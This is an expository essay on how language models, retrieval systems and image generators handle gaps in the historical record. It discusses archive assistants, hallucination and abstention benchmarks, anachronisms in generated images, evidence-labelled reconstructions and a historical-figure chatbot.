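Philosophers have had a similar argument about computer simulations. Sceptics say that a simulation only works out what its assumptions already imply, so its results are predictions that still need evidence. Others take a middle position and call the results *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence that other evidence exists. This description fits Ithaca and Aeneas well. A scholar who remembered every inscription in the training data and saw all the connections would learn nothing from the models, but no real scholar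 can do that. The historian can infer from the ranking that supporting parallels probably exist, use Aeneas to help find them, and then cite the parallels instead of the software.

A bolder view is that a generative model can produce new, synthetic evidence because it finds patterns that no person could find in the same data. That may be true of patterns across thousands of inscriptions, but it is harder to accept for a particular missing word. If two broken stones had identical surviving letters, but one originally had "alliance" in the gap and the other "assembly", Ithaca would give the same list of restorations for both. Similarly, a language model gives the same birth years for Hugh of Thaxted whether or not his charter burned. An X-ray scan would distinguish the stones if it picked up traces of the lost letters.

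The Herculaneum ink images are evidence in the same way a photograph is, although they need checking. A restoration is a hypothesis with a known success rate on similar texts. If that rate is high enough, a historian can say the restoration is probably correct, but using a restored word to prove that a treaty existed still requires another source.

Editors will have to distinguish human from machine restorations in print. Square brackets mark restored letters but don't show whether a person or a program restored them. McGovern and colleagues want editors to label machine restorations. Without labels, future models could train on these restorations as ordinary Greek, and the models' agreement with them would look like independent support.

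## Answering from archives and supplied documents

Software can search an archive for relevant passages and add them to a language model's prompt, so that the model answers from documents as well as from its training. This can supply a documented fact that the model couldn't otherwise provide. If the search misses that fact, though, the result can look the same as if nobody had recorded it.

### From the question to the citation

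The method is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The historical archives of the European Parliament use it for Archibot, an assistant that runs on Claude, and the National Library of Luxembourg uses it for a chat tool that searches its digitised collections. A typical system works like this:

1. The archive scans its documents in advance. Software turns the images into text and cuts the text into passages. A neural network then converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The lists form an index.
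2. When a user asks a question, the same network converts the question into a list of numbers.
3. The software compares this list with every passage in the index and picks the closest few, perhaps five.
4. It puts those passages into the prompt, with the question and an instruction to answer from them and cite them.
5. The model generates the answer, including the citations, token by token.

For a question $q$ and a passage $d$, a common measure of closeness is

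$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d) = \frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

This score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The software ranks the passages by this score. Unless the designers set a minimum, it returns five passages however badly they match, so a search for a lost charter usually returns five charters about other people.

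Suppose that the county record office with the charter of Hugh of Thaxted, the imaginary mason, installs an assistant of this kind. The charter gives his birth year as 1343, but it could drop out at any stage:

| Stage | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Scanning | The office began with its maps and has not reached the charters |
| Transcription | The software reads "Thaxted" as "Chasted" |
| Cutting into passages | Hugh's name ends up in one passage and the date in the next |
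| Search | The charter calls him "Hugo cementarius" (Latin for "mason") and ranks eighth, but the software passes on only five |
| Reading | The model doesn't recognise "the seventeenth year of King Edward the third" as 1343 |
| Answering | The model takes a likely year from its training and cites another mason's charter |

After any of the first five failures, a cautious model would reply that it found no birth date. The user couldn't tell from this reply which stage had failed, or whether the charter had burned centuries ago. The last failure is worse because the reply contains a date and a footnote.

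### What an empty search shows

The worst mistake here is to treat "nothing was retrieved" as "nothing exists". Let $r$ be the probability that a record exists before anyone searches, and $s$ the probability that the search would find it if it did. When the search finds nothing, the probability that the record exists is still

$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{r(1-s)}{1-rs}$$

As a made-up example, suppose the office has digitised 40 per cent of its charters, the software transcribes 80 per cent of those well enough to search, and a relevant charter reaches the top five results 70 per cent of the time. Multiplying these gives an $s$ of 22 per cent. If the record had an even chance of existing before the search, it still has a 44 per cent chance after the search fails. If an archivist who has read nearly everything, with $s$ at 95 per cent, searched instead and found nothing,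 the chance would fall to 5 per cent.

$s$ is high for Shakespeare, because scholars have already done so many searches, and low for Dorothy Soer. The same software, run on the same archive, therefore justifies different conclusions about the two, and the list of retrieved passages doesn't show this.

Sometimes the limits are dates. Archibot's page had instructions to ask only about the years 1952 to 1994 and debates from 1999 to 2004. A user who missed these instructions and asked about a subject debated in 1996 might get no result and conclude that Parliament had never discussed it.

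### Real references and unsupported claims

Even when a search returns something useful, the answer can include claims that the results don't support. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a second language model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the models being tested had to cite a source for every factual claim.

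An automated judge split the answers into single claims, looked up the cited works and read them in full where it could, including PDFs. It then checked whether each work existed as described and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. One answer cited a real paper about the SimpleQA question set and stated that its questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

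These are the results for questions about research papers, as percentages of the claims checked. The last column is calculated from the published figures by subtracting the wrong references from all failures:

| Model | Web search | Wrong reference | Claim not supported | Either failure | Real reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 45.4 |
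| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | No | 28.1 | 73.8 | 75.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Yes | 6.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 46.2 |

Web search removed most of the wrong references for both models. It also halved the share of Claude's claims that cited a real work which didn't support them, but barely changed that share for GPT-5.2. With search on, nearly nine in ten of GPT-5.2's remaining errors had a genuine reference, compared with about six in ten without search, so a reader who checks only that the cited work exists would miss most of them.

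Fan and colleagues give two likely reasons. The models couldn't open PDFs from the links they retrieved, and many papers are available mainly in that format, so the models may have cited works after seeing only a summary. Claude also cited encyclopaedic pages more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers. Claude's lower error rate may therefore be partly due to its choosing sources that are easier to read, though a historian would often prefer the paper or the document behind it. Digitised records are also frequently scans inside PDFs.

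Search didn't always lower the hallucination rate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 33.5 per cent without search and 35.6 per cent with it. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later in the conversation. These percentages are approximate, since the judge agreed with human annotators on 88 per cent of verdicts about content, while two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5 per cent. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may have lower rates.

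### Noticing that the passages are not enough

Before answering, a model should check whether the passages contain an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question and a set of passages as having *sufficient context* if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the passages. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can use it while it is running.

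The paper's examples resemble problems historians face. A passage stating that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient to answer where Bob was born. Nor is one stating that Ali lives in Paris sufficient to answer which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage about Ali becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

Sufficient context can still be false. Rowe's 1709 biography is sufficient context for explaining why Shakespeare left Stratford, because it clearly attributes his departure to deer poaching. A system that checked only for sufficiency would repeat this legend and cite Rowe. The definition also counts contradictory passages as insufficient unless something in them resolves the contradiction, so a system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would fail to report a scholarly dispute it had retrieved.

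Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, was good at judging whether a text contained enough information to answer a question. It agreed with human labels in 93 per cent of 115 difficult cases. Checking whether the text contained the known answer was right in 81 per cent, and that method requires having the answer already.

The models of that period were much worse at acting on such a judgement. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did very well when the passages were sufficient, but when they weren't, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Smaller models often made errors or abstained, even with sufficient passages. In Musique, a set of questions that each require combining several facts, the passages were insufficient for 55 per cent of the questions.

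Leading models still gave the right answer 35 to 62 per cent of the time when the passages were insufficient. They could draw on their training, or combine it with a partial clue in the text. These answers improve a quiz score but cause a problem for historians, because a correct date from the model's training may appear beside a citation to a document that doesn't contain it. A reader who checks the citation can't tell whether the date is correct but badly cited, or invented.

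Joren and colleagues then combined the sufficiency rating with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 per cent. Fine-tuning the open model Mistral 3 on sufficiency labels worked less well, because it abstained more often but also gave fewer correct answers.

Newer models seem much better at the simplest version of the task. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani) asks 204 questions about figures missing from the relevant document, which is surrounded by long stretches of other text. In results updated in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, never invented evidence. GPT-5.5 avoided doing so 98.1 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4 per cent. This is an industry analyst's test, and a missing figure is an easy kind of gap. An archive search more often turns up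 a passage that nearly answers the question, such as the baptism record of a different John Smith.

A model that can search also has to decide when to do so. In a side experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues compared invented works of art and research papers with obscure real ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and were more likely to hallucinate about the real ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure real item leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to make a guess worthwhile. If that is right, models may be least likely to search when they most need to, such as when a question concerns a minor figure who appears in only two or three books.

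### Matching names in Mongol-era sources

A document about someone called Hugh may be about the wrong Hugh. This problem is severe for the Mongol empire, whose people appear in sources in many languages and scripts. One ruler's name can look completely different in two traditions, and two different women's names are both written "Oghul Qaimish". In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) built a benchmark in which a model judges whether two mentions refer to the same person and can answer "same", "different" or "ambiguous".

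The benchmark has 396 pairs of names from 84 people, whose identities the researchers took from existing scholarship. For 160 pairs, they also wrote a short description for each mention, based on a source linked to it, with details such as dates, relatives and offices. The descriptions were not allowed to state that two names belonged to one person or give a person's other names. The researchers discarded an early version that used the same description for different mentions of one person, because a system could find matches by looking for repeated text.

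They tested five models on 108 of these pairs, half of them "same" and half "different", under four conditions of evidence. The models saw the names alone, the descriptions alone, the names with the right descriptions, or the names with descriptions taken from other people. The researchers repeated the last condition with three different mismatches, which is why it has ranges (all figures are percentages):

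| Model | Names: right | Names: "ambiguous" | Descriptions: right | Both: right | Wrong descriptions: right | Wrong descriptions: "ambiguous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32.4 | 64.8 | 87.0 | 100 | 13.9–16.7 | 80.6–85.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.5 | 93.5 | 80.6 | 99.1 | 11.1–22.2 | 77.8–88.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.6 | 95.4 | 92.6 | 99.1 | 0.9–4.6 | 92.6–96.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.4 | 79.6 | 94.4 | 100 | 49.1–50.0 | 2.8–6.5 |
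| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 0 | 94.4 | 88.0 | 57.4–63.9 | 0 |

The first column counts "ambiguous" as wrong, so Qwen3-8B, a small open model that never gave that answer, scores far higher than Sol. On a larger set of 316 pairs with names only, Qwen answered every pair and got 67 per cent right, while Sol answered just 4 per cent, all correctly. If a correct answer earned 1 point, an error lost 3 and abstaining scored 0, Sol would score about 4 points per hundred pairs and Qwen about −32.

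With the right evidence, the four commercial models were almost perfect and hardly ever abstained. The clearest cases are five pairs of different people whose names are written identically. From the names alone, the five models got none of the 25 decisions right. With descriptions added, they got 24 right and answered "ambiguous" on the other. This is good evidence that these models can move from abstaining to answering when given the documents.

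Qwen's results show that names can also cause errors. All 13 of its errors in the "both" condition merged two different people. It had correctly separated ten of those pairs when it saw only the descriptions, but merged them when it also saw the names. For four of the ten, it noted a conflict in dates, offices, places or family in its written explanation but still answered "same". The overall drop in accuracy from 94.4 to 88.0 per cent could be due to chance, but the errors were all false merges, which do the most damage in a database of historical people because a merged entry attributes one person's life to another.

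The condition with wrong descriptions is harder to interpret because the models were told that the descriptions came from other people. "Ambiguous" was therefore a sensible reply, and a low percentage in the "right" column is a sign of caution. The GPT-5.6 models mostly answered "ambiguous", while Gemini mostly still chose "same" or "different" and did no better than chance. A search system that fetched the wrong person's records would not give such a warning, and the experiment doesn't test whether any of the models would detect the error without one.

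The same limit applies to ten extra pairs whose identity scholars have not settled. All five models answered "ambiguous" every time, but the instructions had described the cases as unresolved. Chen and Zhang present this only as a check that the models can use the option. They also point out that the 108 pairs are ones for which good evidence could be found, and that their short, relevant descriptions are much easier to use than real archives. A program that only measured how similar the two descriptions were in meaning got 86 per cent right, so some of the signal is fairly crude.

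### The objection to instant history

Archives have often presented their assistants as more than search tools. The European Parliament's archives told users that their documents could "now speak directly to citizens", and offered "What was the Maastricht Treaty?" as a sample question. When the Parliament's assistant, Archibot, launched, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote that it turned weeks of archival research into "seconds of discovery". An internal demonstration of a pilot at the United States National Archives included the question of how John F. Kennedy's assassination affected the Cold War.

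Critics object that answering questions from archives with an AI assistant promises instant history and blurs the differences between a source, an archive and an account of the past. Digitisation and search also add to the silences that Trouillot described. Scanning can lose evidence such as a change of ink or handwriting, transcription can add mistakes, and the choice of what to digitise often repeats older omissions. Readers can't see these problems when an assistant answers in a tidy paragraph.

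The critics also object to the method. To say how an assassination affected the Cold War, a historian has to choose sources by some stated criterion, ask what each one's author wanted, compare them with other collections and take account of what other historians have argued. An assistant that summarises the five passages closest to the question skips most of this. The National Archives pilot used the label "Expert Archivist" for itself, which dismayed some of the archivists.

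Luxembourg's tool carries a warning that it may give inaccurate information, and answers from archive assistants sometimes include a note that the documents may be biased or that the answer relies only on them. But a general warning doesn't help users decide which sentences to distrust, especially if they asked because they didn't know the subject.

Historians who find language models useful tend to reply that the objection applies to asking a model for history, whereas they give it documents they have chosen. They know roughly what is missing from those documents, and they ask the model to transcribe, translate, compare or find passages. They can then check each result against the page. The critics accept part of this reply and see value in searching an archive in ordinary language, which can bring together documents on one theme that share no keyword or catalogue tag.

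The experiments mostly support this reply. Large models in 2024 did very well when given passages sufficient to answer the question, and the models in the Mongol-era test were close to perfect when they had the names and the right descriptions. But supplying documents doesn't guarantee that an answer stays within them, and the reply depends on a historian who has chosen the documents and will check the results. A member of the public who types a question into Archibot has done neither. For that person the critics are largely right, and a better model alone wouldn't change this, because even a perfect reading of five passages can't show what is in the boxes that nobody scanned.

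### Showing the search

One simple remedy is for the assistant to quote the passage that supports each claim and for a program to check that the quotation appears verbatim in the document. This would catch invented quotations like those ChatGPT gave Sand for Setsuko's diary. It wouldn't catch a genuine quotation that fails to support the claim, but the reader can see the words and judge. A link to the page image also lets the reader catch transcription errors.

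A second model can assess whether the passages are sufficient before the first one answers. If they aren't, the software can search again with other spellings or terms. The judge in *HalluHard* works similarly. After each search, it assesses whether it has enough evidence, and it can refine its query up to five times.

The assistant should also report what it searched. For Hugh of Thaxted, a useful reply might be:

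> I found no birth date for Hugh of Thaxted. I searched this office's digitised charters for "Hugh", "Hugo" and "Thaxted" and read the twenty closest passages. About 60 per cent of the charters have not been digitised, so one of those may give a date.

This is longer than "no record found", but the reader learns from it where to look next. It requires the archive to keep figures on its own coverage and give them to the assistant, because the model can't work them out from the passages.

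Finally, a reply about missing evidence needs a label that matches the work behind it:

| Label | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "Not in the passages I read" | One search |
| "Not in the digitised part of this collection" | A thorough search of all the digitised text, including variant names and likely transcription errors |
| "Not in this collection" | The same, plus a search of everything undigitised, usually by an archivist |
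| "Not known" | Searches of every collection likely to hold the answer, and of the published scholarship |

An assistant can normally justify the first label by itself, and sometimes the second. The other two depend on work that people have done outside the system, some of which is published and can be retrieved by software. For example, an assistant asked when Shakespeare left school could cite Bearman's 2015 statement that the school's records are lost. The reader would then know who made the claim and when, and could check whether anyone had found something since.

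## Images, simulated historical figures and deliberate speculation

An archive assistant that finds no birth date for Hugh of Thaxted can leave the date out and report that it found none. A picture of Hugh, however, has to show him with or without a beard, and with a particular height, cut of tunic and set of tools on his bench, whether or not any document mentions them. Chatbots that play historical figures have a similar problem, because visitors expect the character to answer. Some scholars argue that historians should sometimes fill such gaps on purpose, provided that readers can tell what has been filled in.

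### From noise to a picture

Many image generators are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from pictures. In training, the software takes a captioned picture $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The picture is almost clean when $a_t$ is close to 1 and almost pure noise when it is close to 0. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the caption and the noise level, and estimates the noise. The software then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared error of that estimate. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and a user's prompt, and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise that the network estimates until a clean picture remains.

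Each noise estimate also implies an estimate of the finished picture. Because training penalises squared errors, the best estimate is an average of all the pictures that fit both the caption and the noisy version so far. At first nearly every picture of a medieval mason fits, so the average is a blur of bearded and clean-shaven faces. Fewer pictures fit at each later step, so the blur sharpens into one man. The early steps therefore contain a rough record of what the prompt left open, and the later steps remove it. The finished file stores an invented beard and a chisel copied from a surviving tool in the same way, as pixels.

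Different starting noise produces a different mason, so a user can generate fifty pictures and see what varies. This method has the same weakness as sampling a language model's answers. Popular pictures of Vikings often include horned helmets, so fifty generated Vikings might all wear them, although archaeologists have never found a horned helmet from the Viking Age.

A picture also combines many guesses. If a scene includes twenty independent details, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.08 per cent. A writer with the same information could describe only the three or four best-attested details.

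Diffusion models can also fill in part of an existing picture, which is called *inpainting*. *Analyzing Atypical Local Features in Museum Artifacts using Generative Image Inpainting* (2026) uses this to study intact objects. The method covers part of an object in a photograph and has a model predict what belongs there. The more the real part differs from the prediction, the more unusual the method considers it. If that part had really been lost, inpainting would have replaced the features that made the object unusual.

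### Generated pictures of the past

Magnani and Clindaniel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, compared AI-generated depictions of Neanderthals with a century of scholarship. They used two OpenAI models that are long out of date. DALL-E 3 made 400 pictures of a day in the life of a Neanderthal, and GPT-3.5 wrote 200 paragraphs on the same subject. They asked for expert knowledge in half of the prompts.

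To date this material, they used CLIP, a network that assigns similar lists of numbers to a picture and a sentence about the same thing. They compared the material with 2,063 scholarly abstracts published between 1923 and 2023, picked the twenty years whose abstracts were closest, and averaged those years. The averages fell in the early 1960s for the generated paragraphs and in the late 1980s and early 1990s for the pictures.

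These dates are rougher than they look. Even material that perfectly matched the newest research would be dated to about 2013, the middle of the last twenty years. Twenty years picked at random would average somewhere in the 1970s or early 1980s. The date for the paragraphs is earlier than that range, but the date for the pictures is close enough to it that it may mean only that no period matched well.

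The content of the pictures is better evidence. The most typical ones showed stooped, hairy figures with brow ridges too heavy even for Neanderthals, much like drawings from the early twentieth century. But the scenes also included baskets, ladders and thatched roofs, and sometimes glass vessels and metal tools, which people first made tens of thousands of years after the Neanderthals died out. Muscular men dominated the foreground, and a child appeared only in response to an expert prompt.

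The paragraphs contained fewer obvious errors than the images, partly because text can be vague. Researchers disagree about the extent to which Neanderthals made fitted clothes. GPT-3.5 described clothing made from animal skins, which is compatible with either view, whereas a picture has to show either sleeves or a draped hide.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, tested more recent periods with three open models. They combined 100 everyday activities, such as listening to music, with ten periods between the seventeenth and twenty-first centuries. Each model made ten pictures of every combination, for a total of 30,000. The prompts didn't mention style, but a classifier found that each period had a typical one. The table gives the most common style and its share of the pictures in per cent, and "monochrome" means black-and-white photography:

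| Period | FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion XL, asked for photorealism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | Painting, 88 | Painting, 86 | Engraving, 93 | Engraving, 83 |
| 19th century | Painting, 58 | Painting, 64 | Engraving, 61 | Engraving, 51 |
| 1930s | Monochrome, 77 | Monochrome, 79 | Monochrome, 73 | Painting, 51 |
| 1990s | Photography, 95 | Photography, 96 | Illustration, 50 | Illustration, 56 |

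The models seem to imitate the style of the pictures that survive from each period. Asking for photorealism and discouraging black and white often failed to change this, and for images of the 1930s it replaced photographs with paintings. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić don't count style as a factual error, but it can mislead, because a generated engraving looks like a print made at the time and could be mistaken for a source.

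They also looked for anachronisms. A language model listed objects that might wrongly appear in each scene, and three models that can interpret images voted on whether each object was there. Stable Diffusion 3 did worst, with anachronisms in 20 per cent of its pictures of the nineteenth century and 25 per cent of those of the 1930s. The pictures included headphones in the eighteenth century and a laptop in the 1930s. Audio devices appeared almost every time the language model had listed them, so "listening to music" evidently influenced the picture more than the date did. These rates are approximate, since the method agreed with human judges only 75 per cent of the time and could detect only listed objects.

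Faces are harder to check. A picture gives every visible face a sex, an age and a skin colour, which a written account can leave out. Google's Gemini caused a scandal in 2024 by generating racially diverse Nazi soldiers, which critics blamed on an overcorrection for bias. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić wanted to compare generated faces with the people who did each activity in each period, but they could not establish reliable figures for so many activities, places and times, so they used estimates from GPT-4o. By this measure, FLUX.1 showed too many men, even in cooking scenes from centuries when GPT-4o estimated that most cooks were women. The researchers say such estimates can't replace historical records. Where nobody recorded who did the cooking, the comparison shows only that FLUX.1 and GPT-4o disagree.

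Image models can depict places as generically as they depict periods. *From Clay to Code* (2026) examined generated pictures of Iranian pigeon towers, mud-brick buildings that housed pigeons for their dung. The prompt "Iranian pigeon tower" often produced a mixture of unrelated desert buildings with a vaguely Middle Eastern outline. The models reproduced recognisable shapes but did not capture the reasons for them, such as the local climate.

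Some newer tests may encourage this. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) includes a question on whether a picture accurately reflects the "iconic elements" of a period, such as its clothing and technology. That favours familiar motifs, whether or not they were common at the time. *AnachroBench* (2026) tests models that interpret images. It uses historical photographs to which a Google image model added objects from after 1930 while keeping the people, lighting and style unchanged. The objects were chosen to be unambiguously out of place. A picture of Hugh's village is more likely to contain a belt buckle from the wrong century, which far fewer viewers would notice.

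### Showing which parts are evidence

Archaeologists faced this problem long before image generators, when computer graphics began to make reconstructions of ruined buildings look like photographs. The London Charter (2009), which first appeared in 2006, sets out principles for such reconstructions. According to its later introduction, scholars had complained since the mid-1990s that viewers couldn't tell what realistic reconstructions were based on.

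The London Charter's Principle 4 asks the makers of a reconstruction to tell users whether it shows the existing state of a site, an evidence-based restoration, or a hypothesis, and how uncertain it is. It also asks them to publish their sources and their *paradata*, a record of the decisions that led from the sources to the picture, and to explain which guesses depend on others, such as a roof's position that depends on the guessed height of a wall.

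One way to follow these rules is to colour the model by type of evidence. Cáceres-Criado, García-Molina and colleagues (2022), in *Graphic representation of the degree of historical-archaeological evidence*, did this for the Baker's House, a Roman house at Torreparedones in southern Spain. They divided it into 31 units and rated each from 1 (imagination) to 10 (surviving in its original form), with warmer colours for stronger evidence. A single object could have two ratings, as the flour mill did for its surviving and reconstructed parts. Grouping the levels in pairs, they calculated how much of the house rested on each kind of evidence:

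| Basis of the reconstruction | Share of the area (%) |
|---|---|
| Similar buildings and general context | 52 |
| Written references | 6 |
| Graphic references | 3 |
| Archaeological data | 13 |
| Surviving structures | 26 |

An ordinary picture of the house would show all of these with the same solid walls. Here, the colours show that the surviving stone paving in the hall has a rating of 9. The identical paving in most other rooms has a 7 because the team assumed the builders had used it throughout.

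The ratings describe the kind of evidence, not how likely each part is to be right. The team gave some stairs an 8 even though the excavators found no trace of them, because the rooms had floors at different heights and people must have moved between them. A feature copied from similar houses might be almost as certain and still get a 2. The scales also vary between projects. An earlier reconstruction of Constantinople used the same ten levels in reverse, so a 10 there meant pure imagination.

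Cazzaro (2025), in *Digital 3D reconstruction as a research environment in art and architecture history*, likewise treats a scale of uncertainty and a record of the maker's choices as vital to a reconstruction. Cazzaro also lists other visual methods, including transparent surfaces, wireframes, less sharp lines and a schematic drawing laid over a realistic one. A half-transparent upper storey would be easy to understand without a key, but it couldn't show as many levels of uncertainty as a colour scale.

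Image generators can produce transparent walls and coloured plans if a user asks for them, but without a list of evidence the transparency would be invented too. Saving the prompt and the starting noise may make the picture repeatable, but it doesn't show whether any evidence supports details such as Hugh's beard. To colour the picture honestly, someone would have to find the evidence for every object in it, which is most of the work of making an ordinary reconstruction.

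Inpainting is a partial exception. The user marks the area to fill, so the software has an exact map of the invented part. Publishing that map with the picture would work like the square brackets epigraphers put around restored text, though museums would still have to explain it to visitors. Jana Keck's contribution to the American Historical Association's January 2026 meeting (programme in AHA 2026) concerned how much technical, ethical and legal context speculative generated images need when museums show them beside real sources.

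### A chatbot of Hedy Lamarr

In the summer of 2024, a researcher built a chatbot that played Hedy Lamarr, the Austrian-American film star who co-invented a radio technique called frequency hopping. For 25 days, visitors to an exhibition in Bergen, Norway, could talk to it. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, with 64 instructions covering Lamarr's life, inventions, quotations and manner of speaking. The researcher set the conversation in a Hollywood café in 1951 and instructed the model not to use any knowledge of later events. The chatbot had no archive to search, partly because the researcher wanted to see how well the model could perform with what it had learned in training.

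Some of the chatbot's failures concerned documented facts rather than gaps in the record. The instructions dated Lamarr's role in the film *Ecstasy* to 1933, but the chatbot listed it among her successes of the 1940s. The instructions also mentioned that her parents had opposed her first marriage because her husband, the arms manufacturer Friedrich Mandl, had connections to Mussolini and Hitler. The chatbot called it "a difficult marriage" and left out the politics unless someone asked very precisely. When asked about her heritage, it replied that this was "one of culture and resilience", without mentioning that her parents were Jewish.

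These answers were vague about well-documented facts, some of which were in the prompt, though readers could mistake the vagueness for a historian's caution. Other simulated figures have had the same fault. SchoolAI's chatbot of Anne Frank, for example, avoided naming the Nazis as responsible for her death and talked about learning from the past instead.

The Lamarr chatbot answered just as smoothly when it had no historical evidence to draw on. When its builder asked what Lamarr thought of people simulating her voice without her consent, it replied in the first person that this violated "personal rights and integrity". Lamarr died in 2000, long before anyone could have asked her about chatbots. The chatbot was supposed to portray her in 1951, but it gave a common present-day opinion as hers.

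The role makes an honest answer difficult. If the character says "I don't remember", that is an invented detail about Lamarr's memory. A historian can say "No record survives", but a woman in a café can't say that about her own life. The 1951 limit, meant to prevent anachronisms, also excludes what people later learned about the sources. A careful historian would hesitate to quote Lamarr's ghostwritten 1966 autobiography because she disavowed it, but the character can't know the book exists.

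Few of the design choices helped. The scripted opening and closing messages were reliable because the model didn't generate them. The instructions included a real quotation from Lamarr, that people's brains "are more interesting than their looks, I think". When the chatbot used it in an answer, it wrote "far more interesting" and dropped the "I think". The builder also banned some words the model used often and asked for a period tone, but the model followed only some of the rules.

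The builder now suggests a guide that would lead visitors through Lamarr's letters, patents and press clippings, include notes from the designer and state its own limits. It would speak about Lamarr rather than as her, so it could point out that a letter is missing. This is still a proposal, supported only by one person's experience with one prototype. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4o mini and would probably get the date of *Ecstasy* right, but greater accuracy wouldn't help with the question about her voice, because there is no record of her opinion.

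### Critical fabulation

There is a serious case for filling gaps on purpose. *Venus in Two Acts* (Hartman, 2008) discusses the enslaved women called Venus who appear throughout the archive of Atlantic slavery. One was a girl on the slave ship *Recovery*, whom the surviving documents mention only briefly. Enslavers and officials created most of this archive, so a historian who writes only what it supports may repeat their view of her. Leaving her out would complete the erasure they began, but giving her a full life would mean writing fiction.

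Hartman's response is *critical fabulation*. The writer starts from the documents, rearranges the recorded events, tells them from points of view that the official account excludes, and asks what might have happened or been said. History Today's *Make Believe* describes how Hartman applied the method to case files on young Black women whom the authorities had labelled delinquent or disorderly. Hartman poses counterfactuals, turns reported speech into dialogue and asks questions that the files can't answer. This makes the silences that Trouillot described part of the subject and lets the reader see where the documents stop.

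Hartman also sets a limit, which she calls "narrative restraint" and defines as "the refusal to fill in the gaps and provide closure". She considered imagining Venus and another girl who died on the ship as friends, but admitted that the story would have been a way to console herself. She aimed instead to describe "the conditions that determine the appearance of Venus and that dictate her silence", which are documented even though Venus's life is not.

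Critical fabulation relies on devices that are easy to use in writing, such as "might have", a question, or an admission that the writer has made something up. Language models can produce all of these. A picture of the two girls, however, would show them as either friends or strangers, and any uncertainty about which they were would have to go in the caption.

### Guessing a hidden event

In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) propose using language models for critical fabulation. They argue that the practice has remained rare because reading large archives closely takes so long, and that models could suggest what is missing. To test the idea, they hid events they already knew about.

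Their material came from a collection of 20,686 documents by and about Black writers, thinkers and activists, much of it never widely distributed. They removed every document that substantially overlapped with the training text of OLMo 2, an open model whose training data anyone can search. From the rest, they chose 156 people whose names were rare or absent in that training text. OpenAI's o3 then turned the documents about each person into a timeline of one-sentence events, typically about six. Annotators checked 30 of the timelines and judged 98.3 per cent of the events correct.

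The researchers replaced one event in a timeline with a placeholder, kept its date, and asked a model for the missing sentence. A separate network scored how similar the model's sentence was to the hidden one. A score of at least 73.13 out of 100 counted as correct. Most models stayed below 50 per cent. GPT-5-chat did best, and these are some of its results under different instructions, with and without a hint about the type of event:

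| Instructions | Correct without the hint (%) | Correct with the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the missing event | 51.0 | 55.5 |
| The same, in the role of a storytelling historian | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| The same, but make the answer plausible and factually wrong | 35.9 | 41.7 |

The last row is a reason to doubt the measure. GPT-5-chat was meant to give wrong answers, yet the scoring counted about four in ten of them as correct. The model wasn't given the hidden event, so it couldn't reliably avoid it, but a score that high also suggests that the scoring can accept a sentence that describes the right kind of event for the right person, even if the event itself is wrong.

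One example in the study concerns Tyrone Guyton, a fourteen-year-old boy whom police in California shot dead in 1973. For a hidden event in his timeline, two models generated a grand jury's decision not to indict the officers, and a third generated a Black Panther Party rally in Oakland. The three answers scored 83.87, 77.0 and 74.05, so all passed. A historian would look for the decision and the rally in different records, and evidence of one wouldn't prove the other.

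The results also depend on where the researchers put the threshold. A threshold of 75 would have rejected one of those three answers, and 80 would have rejected two. Sui and colleagues chose 73.13 because, on the 30 checked timelines, it best matched one annotator's judgements of which answers were similar enough. That annotator also reported that the model often misdated events or repeated ones from elsewhere in the timeline. OpenAI hasn't published the training data for the winning model, GPT-5-chat, and that data may include some of the documents. The researchers found no significant sign that such models had an advantage.

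The test hid only documented events, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can recover unrecorded ones. Unrecorded events may differ from recorded ones, just as lost text may differ from surviving text. The models did best on jobs and official positions, averaging 44.8 per cent without the hint, and worst on beliefs and opinions, at 24.9 per cent. A person's thoughts, the hardest to infer from surrounding events, are often what a historian most wants to recover from a hostile archive.

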